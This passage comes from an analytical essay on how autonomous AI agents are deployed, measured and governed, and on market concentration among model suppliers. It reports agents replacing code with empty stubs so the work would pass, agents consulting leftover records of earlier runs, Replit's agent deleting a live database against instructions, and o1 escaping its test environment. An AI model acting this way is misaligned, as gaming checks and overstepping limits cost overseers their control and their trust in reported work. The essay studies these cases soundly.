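Developers also grade systems by how many agents work at once. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a scale that runs from one agent on one job to an orchestrator that keeps agents working continuously through a backlog of jobs, with people stepping in only when something fails. This scale differs from the one in the table, because a lender could have a thousand agents processing a thousand applications overnight without any of them having the goal of lending more.

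### What developers have built

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 systems and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results use the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 people who answered a question about how many steps their system takes before a person intervenes, 68 percent said at most ten and 47 percent said fewer than five.

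In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks beforehand. One system, which helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage but cannot change the stages. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment, with automated checks before any change to the real systems.

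Teams gave reliability as the main reason for these limits. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and nothing catches its errors, it completes five steps correctly 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵) and ten steps only 60 percent of the time. Real agents sometimes notice their own mistakes, so this estimate is pessimistic, but it shows why a firm would want a person to check the work after a few steps. Some teams also let their agents read data but not change it. According to the Berkman Klein Center, a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

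Despite these limits, 83 percent of the developers who had compared their agent with ordinary software or human work preferred the agent. But Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through agent conferences and their own professional networks, so these developers are probably more enthusiastic than most. The average firm may give its AI even less freedom. On the other hand, the data end in November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

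### What AI companies' records add

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on the company's records of how customers use Claude, including in Claude Code, an agent for programmers. The median Claude Code turn, meaning the time from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by about one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat.

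Experienced users also supervised the agent differently. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, though people who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it.

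The company's other source was a sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' own systems take through Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent looked irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones, where the agent had more to decide. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any checks that customers made later.

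Anthropic's Economic Index distinguishes automation, in which a customer hands the model a whole task, from augmentation, in which a person and the model work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77 percent of a sample of businesses' programmed use of Claude as automation, compared with about half of the conversations in its chat app. But automation includes fixed workflows, such as a program that sends every invoice to a model and stores the reply, so the 77 percent figure doesn't measure how much businesses use agents.

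### How long a job can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures what agents can do when nobody intervenes. Its researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results. The curve can be written as

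P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50 percent time horizon.

A horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. In METR's original series, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only about 25 minutes at 80 percent. These two points imply a *k* of about 0.8, and if the same curve held at 99 percent, the horizon would be roughly half a minute. This estimate is rough, because METR has not measured the 99 percent horizon, which would take many more very short tasks. But a lender that can tolerate only one bad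 decision in a hundred cannot plan around the 50 percent horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5, released three months after GPT-5, had a 50 percent horizon of nearly five hours, but its 80 percent horizon was still under half an hour. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the longer run, so a comparison of two models is limited evidence. An agent with a 50 percent success rate can also be reliable on some tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that learns which tasks its agent always completes can assign it those and get a much higher success rate than the average.

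The 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes nearly all of them, few remain to show where its success rate drops to half.

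Estimates of shorter horizons are also uncertain. The larger set of tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and in March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' results by up to a fifth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By this measure, equal doublings do not represent equal progress, and the recent gains are more impressive than the early ones.

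The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with full instructions and software can score the results. METR compares its two-hour task to what a new hire, without an experienced employee's knowledge, could do in two hours. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In November 2026 METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment includes longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

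In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam goes further, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail. Still, his argument fits METR's own finding about messy tasks. Lending is messy in the same way, since it may take years to learn whether a loan was good.

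### Two projects too long for one agent

Groups of agents have completed software projects far longer than these horizons. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program for running and testing JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and many of its bugs were memory errors that Rust's compiler catches. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

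Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three files. He then ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. He watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the copies disrupted one another's work in the shared code repository, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, after he asked for code that would compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewing copies to reject long comments excusing such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

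Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, and Sumner merged the new version only after it passed all of them on every supported system. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the company had an interest in the rewrite succeeding. But Willison (2026), a programmer, inspected his copy of Claude Code and found signs that it was running the unreleased Rust version, which is some evidence that the rewrite works.

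Sumner's workflows completed the Bun port, a year-long project, by combining much shorter jobs, which is close to what Drexler's account of organised services would suggest. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and much of the port could similarly be split into 1,448 files. The port's success therefore does not mean that one agent has a time horizon of a year.

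Google claimed to have needed much less human direction. Its post about its Antigravity software (Google, 2026) reported that agents had built a basic operating system "from a single prompt", using 93 subagents and 15,314 model calls at a cost of $916.92. An orchestrator divided the work among agents that planned, wrote code, reviewed it and tried to break it, while an auditor looked for cheating. The first complete run had finished suspiciously fast because the agents were consulting records of earlier attempts that the team had forgotten to delete. Google then added safeguards and started again.

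Three days after Google's post, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues objected in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that "single prompt" was misleading, because Google also mentioned prompts of many thousands of lines. Those prompts may have been standing instructions for the whole team of agents, in which case the request itself could have been short. Either way, people had written a long description of how to work. The critics also pointed out that Google did not define human intervention, say how many attempts had failed, or check whether the agents copied code from the many student operating systems online. People outside Google could not check its claims because they did not have the prompt, the code or the logs.

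Rabanser and colleagues nonetheless accepted that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. That seems fair. The Bun port is stronger evidence because it had to pass tests that people wrote for another purpose, and because Sumner described his interventions.

### Augmentation, automation and reconstruction

Both projects were in software, where tests are plentiful and mistakes are easy to undo. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, offers an explanation for why other fields are behind. It describes three stages of AI adoption. In the first, augmentation, AI speeds up single tasks while people control the order of work. In the second, automation, routine tasks run with little human attention, but the forms, queues and approvals around them stay the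 same. In the third, reconstruction, firms redesign the work around what AI can do.

With augmentation, a lender's AI would summarize each application for the loan officer. With automation, it would run all the checks and leave the result in the officer's queue. After reconstruction, there might be no application, because a shopper's agent would ask several lenders' agents for terms and accept an offer within limits the shopper had set.

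Rothschild and colleagues say augmentation dominates today, while reconstruction is early and uneven, with coding among the first fields to show elements of it. They attribute this less to the technology than to four obstacles: unclear responsibility when agents make mistakes, data that is hard for machines to use, processes built around people, and safer returns from improving an existing business. Their view is informed opinion rather than measurement, but it agrees with the surveys. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was told that even at Anthropic, research still advances mainly with AI assistance.

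How far a firm has reorganized around AI does not determine whether its software pursues goals. A lender could rebuild its whole business around fixed services, or it could give an agent an open-ended goal while keeping all its existing forms and approvals.

### Bounded tasks under a new name?

Drexler describes "agentic" workflows as a way of organising task-focused behaviour. That description fits most of the business systems that Pan and colleagues studied, and many of them barely qualify as agents.

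Coding agents do count as agents here, because they pursue goals. The copies of Claude that worked on Bun had narrow jobs, but they chose what to read and what to change, and when they could not easily make a function compile, they found another way to meet the target. This produced a result Sumner had not wanted. Keeping the jobs narrow did not prevent the mistake, but it made the mistake easy to find and correct.

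Open-ended goals are much rarer. In Anthropic's sample, the closest match to the invented lending agent is a group of tool calls from agents trading cryptocurrency for profit. The group scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Developers restrict agents largely because the agents are unreliable, so today's limits may loosen as models improve, although Pan and colleagues think firms may choose to keep people involved.

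A limit on each agent also does not necessarily limit the whole system. Google's orchestrator could start only a set number of subagents before its working memory became too full. It then saved the state of the project to files, started a successor with the same goals and shut down, so no single orchestrator had to last for the whole project. In the same way, a lender's instruction to expand its lending could stay in force for years, even if each agent ran for only an hour.

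## Why might general agents with goals win anyway?

Most businesses limit AI to short, fixed workflows because agents make too many mistakes. If that is the main reason, competition could remove the limits as models improve, since a firm that trusts its agents would work faster and at lower cost than one that doesn't. Critics made versions of this argument as soon as Drexler's report appeared. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Comprehensive AI Services* dates the responses of Shah, Ngo and the blogger Peter McCluskey to January 2019, before any language model could write a useful program.

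### Tools and agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that very capable AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so people could have the intelligence without the risk. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that competition would gradually lead people to abandon this arrangement.

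Part of Gwern's case is economic. Drivers want to arrive, and directions are only a means to that. If human approval takes half the time of each decision at a firm that trades shares within fractions of a second, better software can at most double the firm's speed. People also add less as the software gets better. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly lost because of the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

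Chess suits this argument unusually well because everyone agrees on what winning means. But a loan officer who overrules a program may be wrong, or may have information about the customer or the bank's wishes that the program lacks.

Gwern also argues that agents learn and think better than tools, because they can choose their own data, computations and actions. Suppose a system must find a hidden cut-off between 1 and 1,000 by learning whether individual numbers are above or below it. If it picks the numbers itself, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, finding the cut-off in 10 tries. If it receives numbers at random, it needs about 1,500 on average. A system that decides how long to work on each part of a problem can also use more computing power on the hard parts. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became superhuman after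 it began choosing its own moves in games against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

He also gives a short proof that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, which makes it a tool.

But the proof compares the best possible systems, and firms have to choose among the ones they can buy. An agent has to learn when not to act, as Gwern admits, and its extra options give it more ways to go wrong. Choosing data is also a very limited freedom. A program that picks which X-ray to study next gains no control over the hospital. And language models got much of their ability passively, by predicting a fixed body of text, although developers have since made them much better at reasoning and coding through trial and error with rewards. So some freedom to act makes systems more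 capable, but this doesn't imply that more freedom is always better.

Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

### Work that does not divide

Drexler's design requires developers to divide work among services with known tasks. The alternative is end-to-end training, in which developers train one system to turn raw input into the final result and let it learn the steps in between. Older translation software had separate parts for choosing phrases, ordering them and making the result fluent, until a single network trained on pairs of sentences replaced those parts. In his 2019 summary of Drexler's report, Shah pointed out that end-to-end training had also won in computer vision and seemed to be winning in robotics. He agreed that services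 would come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) suggests that general agents might win because some tasks are hard to divide among separate services. He uses writing his comments as an example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and he revised it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

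Ngo argued that parts people can understand will do worse than parts an AI system develops in training, because people do not know the best way to organise thinking. Drexler could avoid this objection by allowing services whose tasks nobody can name. But then each lobe of a human brain would also count as a service, and knowing that something is a service would not help people judge its safety. Ngo also noted that people use the same mental abilities for most of their work, so it would be efficient to put those abilities into one system that picks up new tasks quickly. He summed up the dilemma by saying that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

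Drexler had already replied to part of this in the report. He asked what it would mean to train one system end to end on conversation, driving and AI research, and why anyone would expect that to have a compelling advantage. He gave the example of a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. A system that learned only from driving might handle this badly, so a good car should draw on a component that learned about people elsewhere.

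This reply now looks weak. Developers of foundation models found a single training task, predicting text, that draws on almost every subject. A model trained this way has many descriptions of children chasing balls in its training data. Drexler was right that a car needs knowledge from outside driving, but one general model has turned out to be a good source of it.

### General models against specialised systems

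General models have often beaten specialised ones at work with words and code. In November 2023, Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4, with elaborate prompts but no extra medical training, correctly answered 90.2 percent of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5 percent. Microsoft was the main investor in OpenAI, which made GPT-4, and real patients' cases are much less clear-cut than exam questions.

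OpenAI made a similar comparison in February 2025, using problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. One model, o1-ioi, scored 213 points under contest rules, using a special strategy that OpenAI's researchers had designed to help it generate and select solutions. A later general model, o3, scored 396 without any such strategy, enough for a gold medal. But o3 was a stronger model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation.

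Specialised systems do better where the data look nothing like ordinary text. AlphaFold, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts the shapes of proteins but can't hold a conversation. A small model that sorts invoices well enough may also be much cheaper to run than a large general-purpose one. A comment on *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists, among the insights in Drexler's work, that coordinated small models could beat large ones on narrow tasks.

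McCluskey suggested self-driving cars as a test. He expected a car to contain more than ten separately trained modules if Drexler was right about modules, and fewer if not. The evidence is mixed. In 2024 Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a network trained end to end. In December 2025 Waymo, which was already carrying passengers without a driver, described a large shared model whose parts pass structured information to each other, with a separate check on the planned path. Waymo's design is partly modular and partly end-to-end, so counting the modules would not settle the dispute.

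A bank can use a general model in a fixed workflow without making it a general agent. The success of general models therefore weakens the case for many separately trained components much more than the case for bounded tasks.

### What does human approval cost?

Drexler does not want anyone to tell an AI to cure cancer and then leave it alone. It might misjudge what people would approve of and, in one of McCluskey's examples, put the patients into cold storage. With a lot of help from AI, people would instead break the project into narrower goals that they could check. McCluskey guessed that this would delay a cure by hours or perhaps months, and that most people would accept the delay to reduce the risk.

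Even a one-month delay for checking would lead to many deaths. Cancer killed about 9.7 million people in 2022, or about 800,000 a month. The delay would cause fewer deaths than that, since a cure would not reach every patient at once and clinical trials take time regardless of the software used. Drexler also points out that laws and institutional rules already require human oversight of medical research, so he treats oversight as part of the task.

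The trade-off is easier to calculate for a smaller job. Suppose a lender's agent handles a complicated application in 50 steps of 2 minutes each, and a mistake at any step spoils the result. Working alone, the agent takes 100 minutes. If a person has to approve every step, and each approval adds 30 minutes, the approvals add 25 hours.

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, the agent working alone finishes without a mistake 60.5 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If the approvals catch nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1 percent, and the whole job succeeds 95.1 percent of the time (0.999⁵⁰). So the lender gets 34.6 percentage points of reliability for 25 hours of delay. This is worthwhile when

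*L* × [(1 − (1 − *c*)*p*)ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] > *V* × *n* × *d*

Here *L* is the cost of a failed job, *V* is the cost of an hour's delay, *n* is the number of steps, *p* is the error rate per step, *c* is the share of errors that approval catches, and *d* is the delay per step in hours. With the numbers above, approval is worth the delay only if 0.346 × *L* is more than 25 × *V*, which means a failed job must cost more than about 72 hours of delay.

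As the error rate falls, approval becomes harder to justify.

| Error rate per step | Success without approval | Success with approval | Approval pays if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 78% | 36 hours of delay |
| 1% | 61% | 95% | 72 hours of delay |
| 0.1% | 95% | 99.5% | 571 hours of delay |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99.95% | 5,570 hours of delay |

Suppose an hour's delay costs the lender $100 and a failed job costs $20,000. The approvals then cost $2,500. If the error rate is 1 percent, they prevent about $6,900 in expected losses, so they are worth having. If it is 0.1 percent, they prevent less than $900, so the lender would save money by dropping them.

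Faster agents increase the pressure to drop approvals. If the agent doubles its speed, a lender without approvals finishes in half the time, while a lender with approvals goes from 26 hours and 40 minutes to 25 hours and 50 minutes, a difference no customer will notice.

But a lender can choose something in between, such as having one person check the finished job. Suppose the check takes four hours and catches nine out of ten failures while there is still time to fix them. At a 1 percent error rate, about 96 percent of jobs then end well (0.605 + 0.9 × 0.395). This is slightly better than fifty approvals, with less than a sixth of the delay, though fixing the faults takes extra time. A final check comes too late if the agent paid out the money at step 20, so the lender would also want an approval before any step it can't undo. Experienced users of Claude Code have already moved in this direction,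 approving fewer actions in advance and interrupting more often.

The formula can also give false confidence, because it needs an error rate for the situation at hand. An agent's record on ten thousand ordinary applications is a poor guide to how it will behave when a fraudster has studied its habits.

### Limits without a person at every step

Drexler agrees that the need for speed will shift some decisions to AI, such as those in missile defence and high-speed trading, but he thinks strategy is different. The United States has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, and it still allows a very fast response because people decided in advance what should trigger one. And if an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

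Ngo doubts that the chief executive would last. If the chief executive can't improve on one AI system's advice or another's execution, the company has no reason to employ them. The company might then combine its AI services into one system and tell that system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

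Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority, and they probably will try. But competition can shrink their firms even if nobody removes them, and those who stay may end up approving whatever the software ranks first, like the manager who gets forty proposals a day.

Firms have another reason to limit agents, which is that they remain liable for what their software does. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discounted fare. The airline had argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. Legal claims raise *L* in the formula, and if each remaining error costs more, a falling error rate will remove the limits more slowly.

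Security risks can justify limiting an agent's access. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he told it not to change anything. Replit responded by separating test data from live data and announcing a mode in which the agent could only discuss and plan. It kept the agent available and didn't require a person to approve every line of code.

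Share trading has followed a similar course. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. American rules already required brokers to have automatic limits on the orders their systems could send, and the regulator later fined Knight for inadequate controls. Trading firms still don't have a person approve each order, because they couldn't compete if they did. A limit on total orders takes almost no time to apply, so competition gives firms much less reason to drop it.

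Large software projects have needed modules not only because human memory is limited, but also because modules let engineers find, test and replace a failed part without disturbing the rest. Ngo could reply that AI programmers will need less of this, but when Claude translated Bun, its copies worked on separate files and relied on a test suite that people had written. Drexler argues that separate roles, small steps and transparency also make failures less catastrophic when developers can align AI systems only imperfectly. Developers can use all of these measures around a general model, so the case for them does not depend on Drexler being right about specialised components.

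### Choosing steps and having lasting goals

Competition rewards agents that choose their steps well, but it doesn't necessarily reward agents that have lasting goals of their own. Even the agent told to keep increasing the loan book has a goal that the lender wrote and can withdraw. If it had a lasting goal of its own, it might keep trying to expand lending after the lender told it to stop.

A task can have a narrow subject and still be open-ended. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky saying that a program whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn every available resource into chess-playing machinery. To prevent this, the task also needs limits on time and resources. A translation system with such limits gains nothing by acquiring more computers, however intelligent it is. Drexler thinks nearly all practical tasks have such limits or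 can easily be given them. That is convincing for translation, but less so for running a company, where owners usually want profits to continue indefinitely.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that systems that can't behave as if they want things will also tend to be bad at long tasks. Paul Christiano replied that a system that can say which action would produce the most of something may simply be good at predicting consequences, and need not want the thing itself.

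Soares has a point, since an agent that gives up at the first obstacle won't finish a long job. But persistence can end when the job does, so it is compatible with Drexler's view that AI systems have no drives of their own by default. When software stores a goal in a file and passes it from one run to the next, as Google's orchestrator did, people can read and edit the goal, which they can't yet do reliably with what a model has learned in training.

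*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its developers want. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model used a method its testers had not expected, but it was still working on the task they had given it. This is good evidence that training for results produces resourceful agents, but not that it gives them lasting goals. An agent that kept pursuing the result after its user had cancelled the task would be evidence of a lasting goal.

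## Could a few models and firms supply the whole economy?

Even a lender whose agents have no lasting goals, or one that uses only fixed workflows, depends on the company that supplies its model. Agency is therefore a separate question from concentration, the degree to which a few firms or systems account for most of a market or capability.

### Why most firms stay small

Marx and Engels predicted that capitalism would end with a few giant firms running everything. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who expect a few AI systems to take over are repeating their mistake. He frames the dispute in terms of lumpiness, the degree to which progress, or the supply of a service, comes in a few large pieces rather than many small ones.

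Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small improvements, so one team seldom finds a single idea that puts it far ahead. As evidence, he has noted that if one divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution looks much the same in most fields. He expected machine learning to be no exception. He conceded that this evidence is indirect, because citations may reflect a paper's rank within its field more than the size of the advance. Small improvements can also have a sudden effect when combined. For example, none of the advances behind the atomic bomb produced a nuclear explosion until physicists put them together.

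Services can be lumpy too, if splitting them up is inefficient. Hanson relies on research about when firms make things and when they buy them. A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs tight coordination with its main decisions, or if a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy, which keeps it smaller. For example, a lender can buy identity checks, because a contract can specify the price and the acceptable error rate. Outsourcing the decision about how much risk to take is harder, because that decision affects everything else the lender does. Economists call the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them transaction costs.

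Ngo and Shah expected AI abilities to overlap so much that one system would beat many separate ones. Hanson replies that people have long overestimated how easy it is to build huge firms and huge unstructured programs. He adds that anyone worried about large AI suppliers should first look at the policies that already favour large technology firms, such as regulations with fixed compliance costs and taxes on trade between firms but not within them.

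The theory explains why one company is unlikely to do everything, but not how many companies will sell any one thing. In 1929, a mill owner who bought electricity instead of generating it, as the theory predicts, often had only one utility to buy from.

### One large cost, many tasks

Foundation models are a reason to expect few suppliers. More than four years after Drexler's report, a critic who agreed with much of it argued that Drexler had overlooked them. The report left the impression that developers would train a new model for each task, starting with the cheapest tasks. That is very wasteful when training is expensive, because a developer can train one general model and adapt it to each task at a small extra cost.

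The critic illustrated this with hypothetical figures. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Alternatively, a developer can build a general model for $999 billion and then adapt it to any task for $1 billion. For *N* tasks, the totals in billions of dollars are:

separate systems = 1,000 × *N*

one general model = 999 + *N*

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general model |
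|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

Automating the first task costs the same either way, but with a general model each later task costs a thousandth as much. Developers who spend $500 billion a year on separate systems would automate one task every two years and take two centuries to automate a hundred. If they spent the same amount on a general model, they would automate nothing for almost two years and then all hundred tasks in about ten weeks.

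The saving depends almost entirely on the assumption that adapting the model costs $1 billion per task. If it cost $500 billion, a hundred tasks would cost about $51 trillion, saving only about half the cost of building separate systems. The example also leaves out complementary investment, which every firm has to make for itself however cheap the adapted model is.

Real models have not gone from useless to general in one step either. The critic accepted that each version of GPT was more general than the last, but guessed that going from automating a few valuable tasks to automating almost everything would take only 100,000 to 10 billion times more computing power. That range is wide enough to allow anything from a sudden change to a slow one.

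Specialised models may still do much of the work, because running a model also costs money. Suppose a general model translates a page for 1 cent and a small one does it acceptably for a tenth of a cent. On a billion pages a year, the small model saves $9 million. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. They found that programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while much less capable ones dominated translation and role-play. However, developers often train small models to imitate a large one, so firms that use the small models may still depend indirectly on whoever paid for the large one.

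The critic concluded that only a few firms could supply the best foundation models, since few could afford to train them and firms whose models were far behind would win almost no customers. Demirer and colleagues' data count against the second reason, because at least nine-tenths of the tokens (the pieces of text by which suppliers measure and charge for use) were processed by models well below the most capable on sale.

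### Adding up the market shares

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated shares of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. Aigazine gives its figures for 2025 as 40 percent for Anthropic, 27 percent for OpenAI, 21 percent for Google and 8 percent for Meta. 42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)* adds that several smaller developers shared the other 4 percent. The four largest firms contribute

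40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834

and the rest add at most 4² = 16. Dividing 10,000 by the result gives about 3.5, so this market is as concentrated as one with three or four firms of equal size.

The index can be calculated for related markets too. The ranges below allow for firms whose shares are unknown.

| Market | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Business use of models, end of 2023 | OpenAI 50% | At least 2,500 |
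| The same, mid-2025 | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9% | 2,130 to 2,300 |
| The same, late 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21%, Meta 8% | 2,834 to 2,850 |
| Business use for coding, late 2025 | Anthropic 54%, OpenAI 21%, Google 11% | 3,480 to 3,670 |

The figures for 2023 and mid-2025 come from Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, and those for coding come from 42neurons. The market became more concentrated in the second half of 2025. But OpenAI was far ahead in 2023, and Anthropic led two years later. The index does not measure this change, because it gives a market in which one firm keeps 40 percent for twenty years the same score as one with a new leader every year.

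Estimates of the shares also differ. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and put OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56 percent. The Decoder reports that the executives expected OpenAI to have 53 percent in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18 percent each, which would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 3,457. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, and each found that the company it had invested in led the market. That is a good reason not to rely on either ranking, though it need not be bias, because they surveyed different firms. Both sets of figures do describe a highly concentrated market.

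*Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) argues that nobody can measure the whole market well, because data on revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic are incomplete and not comparable. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard that also tracks how easily new firms enter, how often the ranking changes, how easily customers switch, and who has access to essential inputs.

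### A lead that lasts a few months

On several of these measures, the market looks more competitive. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight developers each offered the best-performing model at some price, up from two about three years earlier, and a model usually held that position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. The eight include firms whose cheap models are the best at their price, so fewer than eight may be able to build the most capable model.

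Demirer and colleagues found similar turnover in which models people use. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of tokens on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models at the end of their study had only 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier.

Most businesses switch models less readily than OpenRouter's customers, who chose a service designed for switching. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's cloud, where about half of the firms used a single model in any given month. Most of the others put more than 90 percent of their use on one model. These firms may be free to switch, but switching can take work. For example, a lender that has tested one model on thousands of old loan applications has to repeat the tests on any replacement.

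Rivals are also gaining among consumers. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, yet its share of the worldwide audience fell below half for the first time, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in Kalak's *ChatGPT Faces New AI Competition as Rivals Gain Global Market Share*. Rivals may find it easier to gain while the whole market is growing. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2026) quotes researchers who warn that the leading assistants may coexist less comfortably once growth slows and capital becomes scarcer.

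### Free models, slightly behind

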